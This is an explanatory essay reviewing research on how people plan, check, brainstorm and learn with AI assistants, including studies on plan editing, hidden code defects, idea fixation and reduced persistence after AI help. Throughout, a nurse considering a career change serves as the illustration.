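*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when the assistant plans first and the person can edit the plan. The researchers asked 248 people to complete six everyday errands with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. One group could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. A second could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

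The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. They had chosen the errands so that the agent's original plan was flawed for three and correct for the other three.

| Errand | Original plan | After users could edit | Correct result, no involvement | Editing only | Supervising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
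| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 did, and on average they made the plans slightly worse. They improved only the plan for exchanging currency. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them unless someone split the step, which most people didn't do. For the alarms, where the original plan was already right, editing made the agent's results significantly worse.

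Supervising the agent helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could tell when they saw it. He et al. conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The comparison is fair, but the trip was the only task on which supervision significantly raised the share of correct results, and the averages with and without supervision are nearly identical.

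These results probably make editing look worse than it would be for the nurse. The participants were running errands for imaginary people and had to learn an unfamiliar format, and the mistake they fixed would have caused problems only for this particular agent. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a very old model, and a current agent would make fewer mistakes on such errands, so an editor would have less to correct and more chances to make a good plan worse. But a plan for changing careers depends on facts about the nurse's life that she knows and the agent doesn't, so she has much more to contribute than someone checking the steps for setting an alarm.

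People who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. They were no better at telling which plans to trust, so their lower confidence didn't reflect better judgment.

### Plans that look right

Among the participants who couldn't edit, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan to produce a correct outcome, though it never did. He and colleagues think the plans misled people by seeming plausible, since the plans were clearly organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant who found the planning difficult wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

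The researchers' measure of trust is also flawed. They counted trusting any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, including the credit card plan, which worked 78% of the time without human involvement. They counted trusting the Japan plan as correct, even though it almost always led to the wrong trip. So the participants weren't quite as gullible as the overall figures suggest. They often couldn't have told from a plan's text whether it would work, and someone who read the Japan plan carefully before approving it would have been no better off than someone who skimmed it.

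Designers can try to make people examine a plan more closely by adding a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users stop and think before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tried this with 214 people on five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants judged how ready the work was, responded to a prompt about the plan, then judged the work again and wrote feedback.

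For the assumptions prompt, people picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when it included that step. If the nurse's plan allowed ten hours a week for study, for example, she might notice that the AI had assumed her children would be asleep by eight. For the what-if prompt, people picked the most critical step and said how the outcome would change if that step failed or was altered. One group got both prompts, and another just clicked a button to proceed.

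The aim was to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output without checking it enough. People who got the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than those who got the what-if prompt. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend asking about assumptions. But the what-if group did worst, so comparing the two groups makes the assumptions prompt look more effective than it may be. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the people who had no prompt.

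A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, points the other way, with the assumptions prompt cutting the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, since this analysis also reverses the raw order of all four groups and, contrary to the raw results, makes tasks with errors look easier to judge than those without. If so, the assumptions prompt worked better than no prompt. The published results leave it unclear whether the prompt helps.

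In the companion interviews, twelve people thought aloud as they worked. Five went to the draft before the plan, and another three used the plan only for reference. Both prompts got people to go back to steps they hadn't read and source material they had skipped. A forcing function can at least make sure that the person approving a plan has looked at it. But GPT-4o also wrote the multiple-choice options for the assumptions prompt, so people could choose an assumption without having to find one.

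### Checking without finding out

Even people who work hard at checking may not learn whether the result is right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers traced what participants did in the 71 such cases with usable results:

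- In 65 cases, they did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they checked something related to the requirements of the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
- In 30, they recognized it.
- In 26, they fixed it, and in two more they fixed it by another route.

People did extra checking in more than 90% of cases but fixed the defect in only 39%. They often didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

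One task was to add up a member's charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the error, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Someone who had broken down the task herself would probably have listed the three kinds of charge and known to test each one. When the agent does the whole job, the person checking it has to reconstruct that list, and many participants never did.

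The time logs fit this explanation. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, and they spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that participants may have been reading or reasoning, though they can't tell from a pause what anyone was thinking. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognizing what they revealed.

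Skill also mattered, with beginners resolving 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, and the success rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so these numbers depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that people can delegate the steps and spend the effort they save on checking. The nurse is a beginner at changing careers, and she could ask the assistant a dozen follow-up questions about her plan without asking whether employers accept the course it recommends.

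A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. A career plan is unlikely to provide even this warning, since a bad step may not visibly fail for a year.

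### What a finished plan leaves out

Participants who planned long-term projects in Wang and Liu's study said in interviews that ChatGPT helped them divide a large goal into manageable steps. But the plans were often generic or idealized, and participants wanted them to include more about uncertainty and what might go wrong. The nurse might get a schedule with a course in the autumn, a project in the spring and job applications in the summer, but nothing about what to do if she fails a module or her son is ill for a month.

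People also leave such things out of their own plans, but someone who makes a plan herself knows which parts were guesses. If she wrote "project, three months" because she had to write something, she will treat the figure as a guess. In an assistant's plan, a guess about how long a project takes can look just like a fact about when a course begins.

One response is to show people the reasons behind a plan as well as its steps. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning assistant that turns what a person says into an editable graph. The points on the graph are the person's beliefs, preferences, constraints and factual claims, and the arrows show how one affects another. For a holiday, the size of the group might affect the type of accommodation, which affects how to divide the budget. The arrows can also represent a conditional preference, such as wanting somewhere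 cheap but being willing to pay more for a place with verified reviews, which a simple list would treat as two separate wishes.

The nurse might tell such an assistant that she wants evening classes because her mother can look after the children on Tuesdays. If her mother moved away, the graph would show which parts of the plan depended on that arrangement. The system also separates the reasoning she has confirmed from the assistant's own proposals, so she could see which parts of the plan came from her. When it is unsure about an important connection, it may ask her, for instance, whether she would still want evening classes if she had daytime childcare. It asks at most one such question per turn, to avoid interrupting her too often.

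Wang and colleagues compared the system with an ordinary chatbot in a study of 12 people. They report that the system brought out unstated reasoning, made revisions more targeted, and increased people's trust and sense of agency. The sample is very small, and greater trust is good only if the plans deserve it, as the currency plan shows. The graph also has the same weakness as any other plan an assistant drafts. A language model works out the connections and the user confirms them, so she can approve an account of her own reasoning as carelessly as she might approve a list of steps. If she hasn't realized that she will need a reference from her manager, the graph will leave that out unless the model supplies it.

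## Who comes up with the ideas

If the nurse asks an assistant for ten occupations that would use her training, the assistant generates the options and she chooses among them. Psychologists call generating options divergent thinking and narrowing them down convergent thinking. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes both as part of every stage of creative work, with divergent thinking dominating the early stage, when people look for ideas and outline them.

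Having the assistant suggest occupations and the nurse choose among them seems sensible, because a language model can list ten in seconds and only she can say which she would want to do all day. This works well only if reading the list doesn't limit what else she can think of, and if she chooses carefully from it.

### Ten ideas, in either order

Suppose she spends half an hour writing down ten ideas by herself. Six are nursing jobs outside the hospital, such as school nursing. The others are midwifery, teaching, health data analysis and opening a café. She shows the list to the assistant and asks what is missing. It points out that seven of the ten are still patient care, and adds three jobs she had never heard of, such as coordinating clinical trials, which brings the list to 13.

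Or she could ask the assistant first. It lists ten jobs, and she deletes four that pay too little, rewords one and adds school nursing. After five minutes she has seven options, which are probably more realistic on average than her own ten.

The nurse loses the café this way, because it makes no use of her training and so wouldn't be on the assistant's list. It may well be a terrible idea, but she had some reason for writing it down. Perhaps she would like to run something herself, which would affect how she sees every other option. People can learn what they want from their own bad ideas, but by deleting jobs from someone else's list, she mostly learns what she doesn't want. Tate gives a similar reason in *Think First* for having students think before they turn to AI: they already know a lot about their interests, experiences and circumstances that the AI doesn't.

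The order may also matter because of fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example one has already seen. Once the nurse has read "health data analyst", similar jobs come to mind more easily and very different ones less easily. A decent list also gives her less reason to keep looking. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which novice designers who used AI image generators stuck more closely to an initial example and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

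People can also fixate without AI. Six of the nurse's own ten ideas were variations on the job she has. An example from a distant enough field can even widen the search for ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites research in which people had more novel ideas after seeing analogies from unrelated fields. The assistant's suggestion of clinical trials might do this for someone who has been thinking only about wards.

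### Whether help makes people less creative later

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who have had AI help are less creative when they next work alone. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, with two minutes for each. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, a second saw seven brainstorming strategies based on the SCAMPER checklist, and a third had no help. Everyone then played Snake for a minute and worked on a fourth object without help.

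The second experiment tested convergent thinking by asking 640 people to find a word that goes with three others, as "book" goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm". On the first three problems, people saw GPT-4o's answer, hints (words associated with each of the three), or nothing. They then did two more problems without help.

| Unaided performance, compared with people who never had help | After ready-made ideas or answers | After strategies or hints |
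|---|---|---|
| Originality of uses | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Variety of each person's uses | No detectable difference | Lower |
| Number of uses | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Word problems solved | No detectable difference | 10.6 points lower (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6) |

Kumar and colleagues warn that AI help "may inadvertently hinder independent creative performance". The harm in their study came from help meant to make people think for themselves. These results suggest that a nurse who has read a list of ten occupations would be no worse at thinking of an eleventh, but one who has followed an assistant's method for brainstorming careers might do worse.

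There are also reasons to be cautious about the harm. Judging by the test statistic, the kind of help people had received explained at most about 2% of the variation in originality. In the second experiment, the researchers seem to have counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which would make the interval too narrow if people who solve one problem tend to solve the next. The hints also took longer to read than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people who got them may have been more tired by the end. Six minutes is also very little time to learn a strategy.

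Other experiments also show little sign that ready-made ideas do lasting damage. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) had 196 university students improve a product, then invent one without AI. Students who used ChatGPT freely on the first task came up with more creative solutions than those who worked alone, but the two groups were about equally creative on the second.

Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment by Lira and colleagues in which people practiced writing cover letters. Those who practiced with good AI-written examples put in less effort, but later wrote better letters unaided than those who had used web search or received personal feedback from human editors. Cover letters have conventions that people can learn from examples, while examples help much less with thinking of unusual uses for a shoe. Choosing a career is somewhere in between, since people can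 learn what kinds of job exist but not which one they want.

### Who goes first

Wong and Qiu had a third group of students come up with their own ideas first and then use ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. On the first task, this group's solutions were less creative than those of the students who used ChatGPT freely, and no better than those of the students without AI. On the second task, which everyone did without AI, this group's solutions were more creative than those of both other groups. So thinking first was better for students who wanted to improve at inventing things, even though using ChatGPT freely gave the best product that day.

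It isn't clear how much of this was due to the order. The third group was also told how to work with ChatGPT, and more often asked it to improve their own ideas, while the free users mostly told it to produce the solution. This difference in use statistically accounted for the third group's later advantage in originality over the free users. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would need another group that started from ChatGPT's ideas and got equally detailed instructions for improving them.

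Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use AI without telling them how to use it. Kewenig and colleagues cite this as evidence about knowledge work, though the participants were 393 American adults recruited online. They played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They wrote an essay defending their decision, with seven documents to draw on. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. About half had 10 minutes and the rest 30.

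Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer.

| Measure | AI at the start | AI throughout | AI at the end | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
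| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 10 minutes | 1.96 | 1.85 | 1.94 | 2.11 |
| Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| One-sidedness, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

When people had only ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end. But neither group that started with AI did reliably better than people who had none, so part of the gap may be due to late access being disruptive. Of the people who got the chatbot with about three minutes left, 38% said they couldn't use it effectively.

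With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. The two groups that started with AI averaged about 1.2 points lower on their essays than the two that didn't. No two groups' scores differed significantly after Zhi and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the 1.2-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so the reversal is probably real. Pooling the groups after seeing the results makes the reversal look a little more certain than it is. The people who started with AI also remembered less of the documents, but the drop was clearly significant only for those who had AI throughout.

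Late access did not improve essay scores, which were practically identical to those of people with no AI, but it did make people's arguments more balanced. Of the 48 people with late access, 15 became less one-sided once they had the chatbot. Eight of these 15 had argued only against the company's offer, and they added about two arguments in its favor that the chatbot had also given.

Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned. Among people without AI, those given 30 minutes made about two more of these arguments than those given ten. The difference was 1.8 among people who got AI at the end, but less than 0.3 among those who had it at the start or throughout, which is consistent with fixation.

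Some of the difference was inevitable, because only arguments on a fixed list counted as valid, and each one the chatbot supplied left fewer for people to find themselves. But this can't explain the contrast between early and late access, because with 30 minutes, both groups saw about four valid arguments from the chatbot and had 20 minutes without it. Another possible explanation is that people who began with the chatbot read less. When they had more time, people who started alone looked at many more documents while writing, but people who started with AI looked at hardly any more. Similarly, the nurse might read the assistant's summary of a job and never call the friend who does it.

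She has months to choose a career, so the longer sessions are the better guide for her. But if she has only ten minutes after the children are in bed, and would otherwise put off the question for another year, starting with the assistant's list could still be better.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

A week later, the nurse may not remember which ideas were hers. Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people write 40 very short ideas for solving eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About six days later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and who had written the sentence.

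| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they took credit for it more than 60% of the time. They were nearly as confident as when they had done everything themselves, and no more confident when right than when wrong.

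According to source monitoring theory in psychology, people rarely store a record of where an idea came from. They infer it later from cues, such as how familiar the idea feels and what thinking they remember doing. Someone who has written about an idea remembers thinking about it and can easily mistake this for having come up with it. The same thing happens between people, who sometimes leave a brainstorming session believing that a colleague's idea was their own.

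The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. People saw only the sentences in the memory test, not the original ideas, and 58% said that the writing style could help them tell who had written something. Someone who recognized her own phrasing might guess that the idea was also hers. That guess would be right only when the idea and sentence had the same source, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Guessing this way would also make people's memory for their own ideas look better than it was. In addition, a few words about ocean plastic are much easier to forget than the moment when someone first considered leaving nursing.

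Forgetting that a chatbot suggested a goal might even help the nurse care more about it, since the people in Chi and colleagues' experiment felt little ownership of goals that they knew an AI had written. But she would then have less reason to wonder what else could have been on the list. If she believes that data analysis was her own idea, she may take this as a sign that it suits her, even though it was the third item in a chatbot's reply.

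### Questions instead of finished ideas

Designers might avoid some of these problems by having the assistant ask questions. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel tested this with 486 people in the UK, who had to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some had an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The rest wrote down an initial idea and then got one of three kinds of help from the same model:

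- It rewrote their idea, which could be no longer than ten words, as a better and fuller one.
- It suggested three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the one they chose.
- It offered facts about car technology and analogies from other fields, and then asked questions that led them to develop an idea further.

Four people who had worked in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. Compared with working alone, rewriting (effect size d = 0.55) and questions (d = 0.36) improved the quality of ideas. Suggestions (d = 0.13) and the ordinary chatbot (d = 0.02) made no detectable difference.

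People who answered questions felt more ownership of their ideas than people whose ideas the model rewrote (d = 0.57), and their ideas differed more from one another (d = 0.76). Answering questions kept most of the gain in quality, but people found the task much more demanding (d = 0.86).

Maier and colleagues also read 20 conversations of each kind. In 90% of those with rewriting, people accepted the model's version without developing it further. In the conversations with questions, everyone developed their idea substantially, and 40% added something new. For example, one person started with the idea of using a car's cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that these cameras work in low light and infrared, the person thought of using them to detect threats.

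This is encouraging, but the paper is unclear about who came up with the alternative ideas in the version with questions. It attributes them to the participants in one place and to the model in another, so some of the gain may come from the model's ideas and analogies rather than its questions. The researchers say that questions preserve ownership, but they compared them with other kinds of AI help, not with working alone. The ten-word limit applied only to rewriting, and it may have reduced ownership there by leaving people little to contribute. However, a second experiment on product ideas, with 640 people and the same 15-word limit for everyone, led to the same conclusions.

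More effort doesn't always mean better thinking, either. The suggestions took almost as much effort as the questions, but people who got them mostly added minor details that the model had already proposed. Differences in effort explained only 3% of the variation in ownership. The experiment also had no later task without AI, so it doesn't show whether questions leave people better off when they work alone. They may not, since Kumar and colleagues found that strategies and hints left people worse off.

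### Whether more options lead to better choices

A defender of AI-generated lists could say that this overlooks their main benefit, which is that more and better options can make people think harder about what they want. The nurse may not ask herself whether she would miss her patients until she has to compare midwifery with data analysis. And if she had never heard of clinical trials, she could not have thought of them on her own.

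Some of the evidence supports this. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, the people who got the chatbot late used it to find arguments on the other side. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity* also suggests that ChatGPT can supply useful counterpoint ideas, although using it made the creative task less enjoyable. In a field experiment that Tulane University describes, researchers randomly chose which of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm got ChatGPT. Those who got it had more novel and practical ideas during an ordinary working week. However, it helped only employees who thought critically about their own work. The researchers couldn't randomly assign that habit, so these employees may have differed in other ways too.

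Lists only improve people's thinking, though, if people use them well. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, the AI's ideas averaged 3.25 out of 5 for originality, nearly half a point more than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. People were free to copy all seven of the AI's ideas, but they submitted only about five ideas per object, and these were no more original than those of people who had seen none. Either they couldn't tell which ideas were better or they preferred their own. People did use the AI's answers to the word problems, probably because it takes a second to check that "book" goes with "shelf", but a suggested career is much harder to check.

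Having more options did not help much in the other experiments either. People who could consult the chatbot for the full 30 minutes saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in its replies but used 4.4 in their essays, fewer than the 5.1 used by people who had no chatbot. Maier and colleagues found little or no further development of the idea in 80% of the conversations they read where the model made suggestions.

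None of these experiments shows whether people choose badly among goals, because other people or software judged the results. Ignoring the AI's ideas counted against participants in the shoe task, but a nurse who rejects nine sensible jobs because she knows what she wants has chosen well. To find out whether longer lists help, researchers could ask people facing a real decision to write down their own options, show a random half of them more options from an assistant, and record everyone's reasons for their choice. They would need to ask again a year later, when people who chose a new career had spent time in it.

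## Persistence and ability once the assistant is gone

Sooner or later the nurse will have to plan something without the assistant. In a meeting, her ward manager might offer her a three-day week and ask what she would do with the other two days. Unaided performance is how well a person does a task like this once the assistant is gone, and persistence is whether they keep working at a question when no answer comes.

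How well someone plans with an assistant is little evidence of their persistence or ability without it, because the assistant may account for everything that makes the plan good. Practice that goes smoothly can even leave people less able to manage alone, so someone may perform better with help but worse later without it.

### Difficulties worth having

The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make practice slower and less pleasant but improve what people can do later. A student who closes her textbook and tries to recall the chapter will make mistakes and feel that it is going badly, but she will usually remember more a week later than if she had reread it. The words seem more familiar with each rereading, and people often mistake that feeling of ease for learning.

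Effort helps a student only if it goes into something she will later need to do. A noisy classroom makes studying harder without teaching her anything, and a problem far beyond her ability gives her nothing to practice. The drop in felt effort that Yu and colleagues measured could therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on which effort the chatbot saved. The nurse loses nothing if an assistant formats her timetable, but she might lose something if it also works out why the course has to come before the project.

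### A few minutes of help with fractions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI help is taken away. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments, each about 15 minutes long. In the first two, people solved fraction problems that got progressively harder. In the third, they read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

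About half the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants had been told that the assistant wouldn't be available for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem and were paid the same regardless of how well they did.

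| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Practice problems | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved alone, after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

People solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group while they had the assistant, but solved fewer and skipped more once it was gone. The difference in skipping in the second experiment was the only one small enough to be due to chance.

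The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, who had GPT-5 to supply the answers, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with three easy problems before anyone had help, and the gap in solve rates between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

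The second experiment has a different weakness. Its instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Some of the six-point difference may therefore come from using pen and paper. The first experiment gave the control group no such advice, and people who had used AI still did worse, so the two flaws together probably don't explain the whole effect. But six points is a better guide than 17 to how much a few minutes of help matters.

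### What people asked for

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group said how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
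| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but this doesn't show that only asking for answers does harm, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it practiced alone, as the control group did, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably unusually diligent or interested in fractions.

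If diligence helps explain why these people did so well, a lack of it could help explain why the people who asked for answers did badly. The groups had similar scores at the start, but those scores came from three easy sums, which wouldn't show who was going to lose interest. Liu and colleagues also say these comparisons aren't necessarily causal.

### Why people gave up

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, because wrong answers weren't penalized. That seems too strong, since someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip, however motivated she is.

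Their explanation is that AI changes what people expect. If an assistant finishes tasks in seconds, ordinary work starts to feel slow and hard, which makes the assistant more attractive next time. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. They didn't measure expectations or confidence, but the idea fits Yu and colleagues' finding that people who had to use a chatbot for two tasks chose it more often afterward.

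Annoyance at losing a useful tool may explain the results. To control for this, Liu and colleagues also gave the control groups in the last two experiments a sidebar and removed it at the same point. This rules out the change of screen as an explanation. But the sidebar held only solutions people had already seen or tips such as reading the question first, and people would miss these less than an assistant with every answer. The researchers also tested people immediately, when any annoyance would have been fresh.

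Or people may have lacked practice. One of the three final fraction problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem, which the control group had already tackled without help. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, so it is possible to work out how people did on the problems they attempted:

- First experiment: 0.57 / 0.80 = 71% correct after AI help, against 0.74 / 0.89 = 83% in the control group
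- Second experiment: 0.71 / 0.90 = 79% correct after AI help, against 0.77 / 0.93 = 83% in the control group

People who had used AI were less accurate even when they tried. They might not have tried hard, but the simpler explanation is that they had practiced less.

Missed practice explains the reading experiment less well. Adults don't become much better readers by answering five multiple-choice questions, so people with AI missed little useful practice, yet their solve rate was 13 points lower. This is the paper's best evidence that people put in less effort or were annoyed, but it comes from the smallest experiment. If any answer that took under five seconds counts as a skip, the AI group skipped roughly 20 questions and the control group skipped two or three.

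A better test would include a group that watched a video instead of practicing. These people would miss as much practice as the AI group but wouldn't get used to instant answers. If both groups then gave up equally often, the missed practice would be enough to explain why the AI group gave up. Testing some people the next day would show whether the effect outlasts any annoyance at losing the assistant.

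### School math with and without guardrails

A larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar loss among students who had more reason to try. In the fall of 2023, the researchers gave nearly a thousand high school students different kinds of help with math. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the trial as four 90-minute sessions at one school in Turkey. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, and the students practiced and then took an exam without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

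Some students practiced with their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice grades | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam grades | 17% lower | No detectable difference |

The GPT Tutor results show why researchers need to test people without help. The students' practice grades more than doubled, but on the exam they did no better than students who had used a textbook.

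Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and Dolan reports that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to give hints, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two protected students. A current model would get almost all of these problems right, so students would at least be copying correct work. That might reduce the harm but probably wouldn't remove it, since Liu's participants had a reliable assistant and still did worse alone.

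The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write all the code. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

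According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some spent as long as 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is a clear example of a desirable difficulty.

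Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
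| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People who delegated the whole task saved a few minutes but learned very little.

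But the people with the lowest scores sent the assistant between 5 and 15 messages each and took longer than anyone else. They mostly asked it to check or repair code they didn't understand. Sending many messages and spending a long time evidently didn't prevent low scores. What people were trying to find out seems to matter more. Two people let the assistant write all their code and still got the best scores, by asking about it afterward.

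These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have learned more because of their curiosity. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which would push people toward delegating. The overall comparison is more reliable because it was randomized.

In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, some of them after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI, so some of the participants they counted as unaided may have used it.

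### When less effort teaches more

AI help can also save people effort while improving their skills. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some people then practiced by rewriting a cover letter alone, some practiced with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles, and some didn't practice. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

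People who practiced with AI reported less effort and pressed about a quarter as many keys as people who practiced alone, yet they wrote better letters (d = 0.38). Their lead was just as large a day later (d = 0.41). By then, people who had practiced alone did no better than people who hadn't practiced at all, so their extra effort appears not to have helped.

In a further experiment with 2,003 people, some only looked at a letter that the AI had improved. They spent about three minutes less than people who practiced alone, and learned as much as people who used the tool. Readers can see the conventions of a good letter in the letter itself, but they can't tell from the answer to a fraction problem how someone solved it. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to math or programming.

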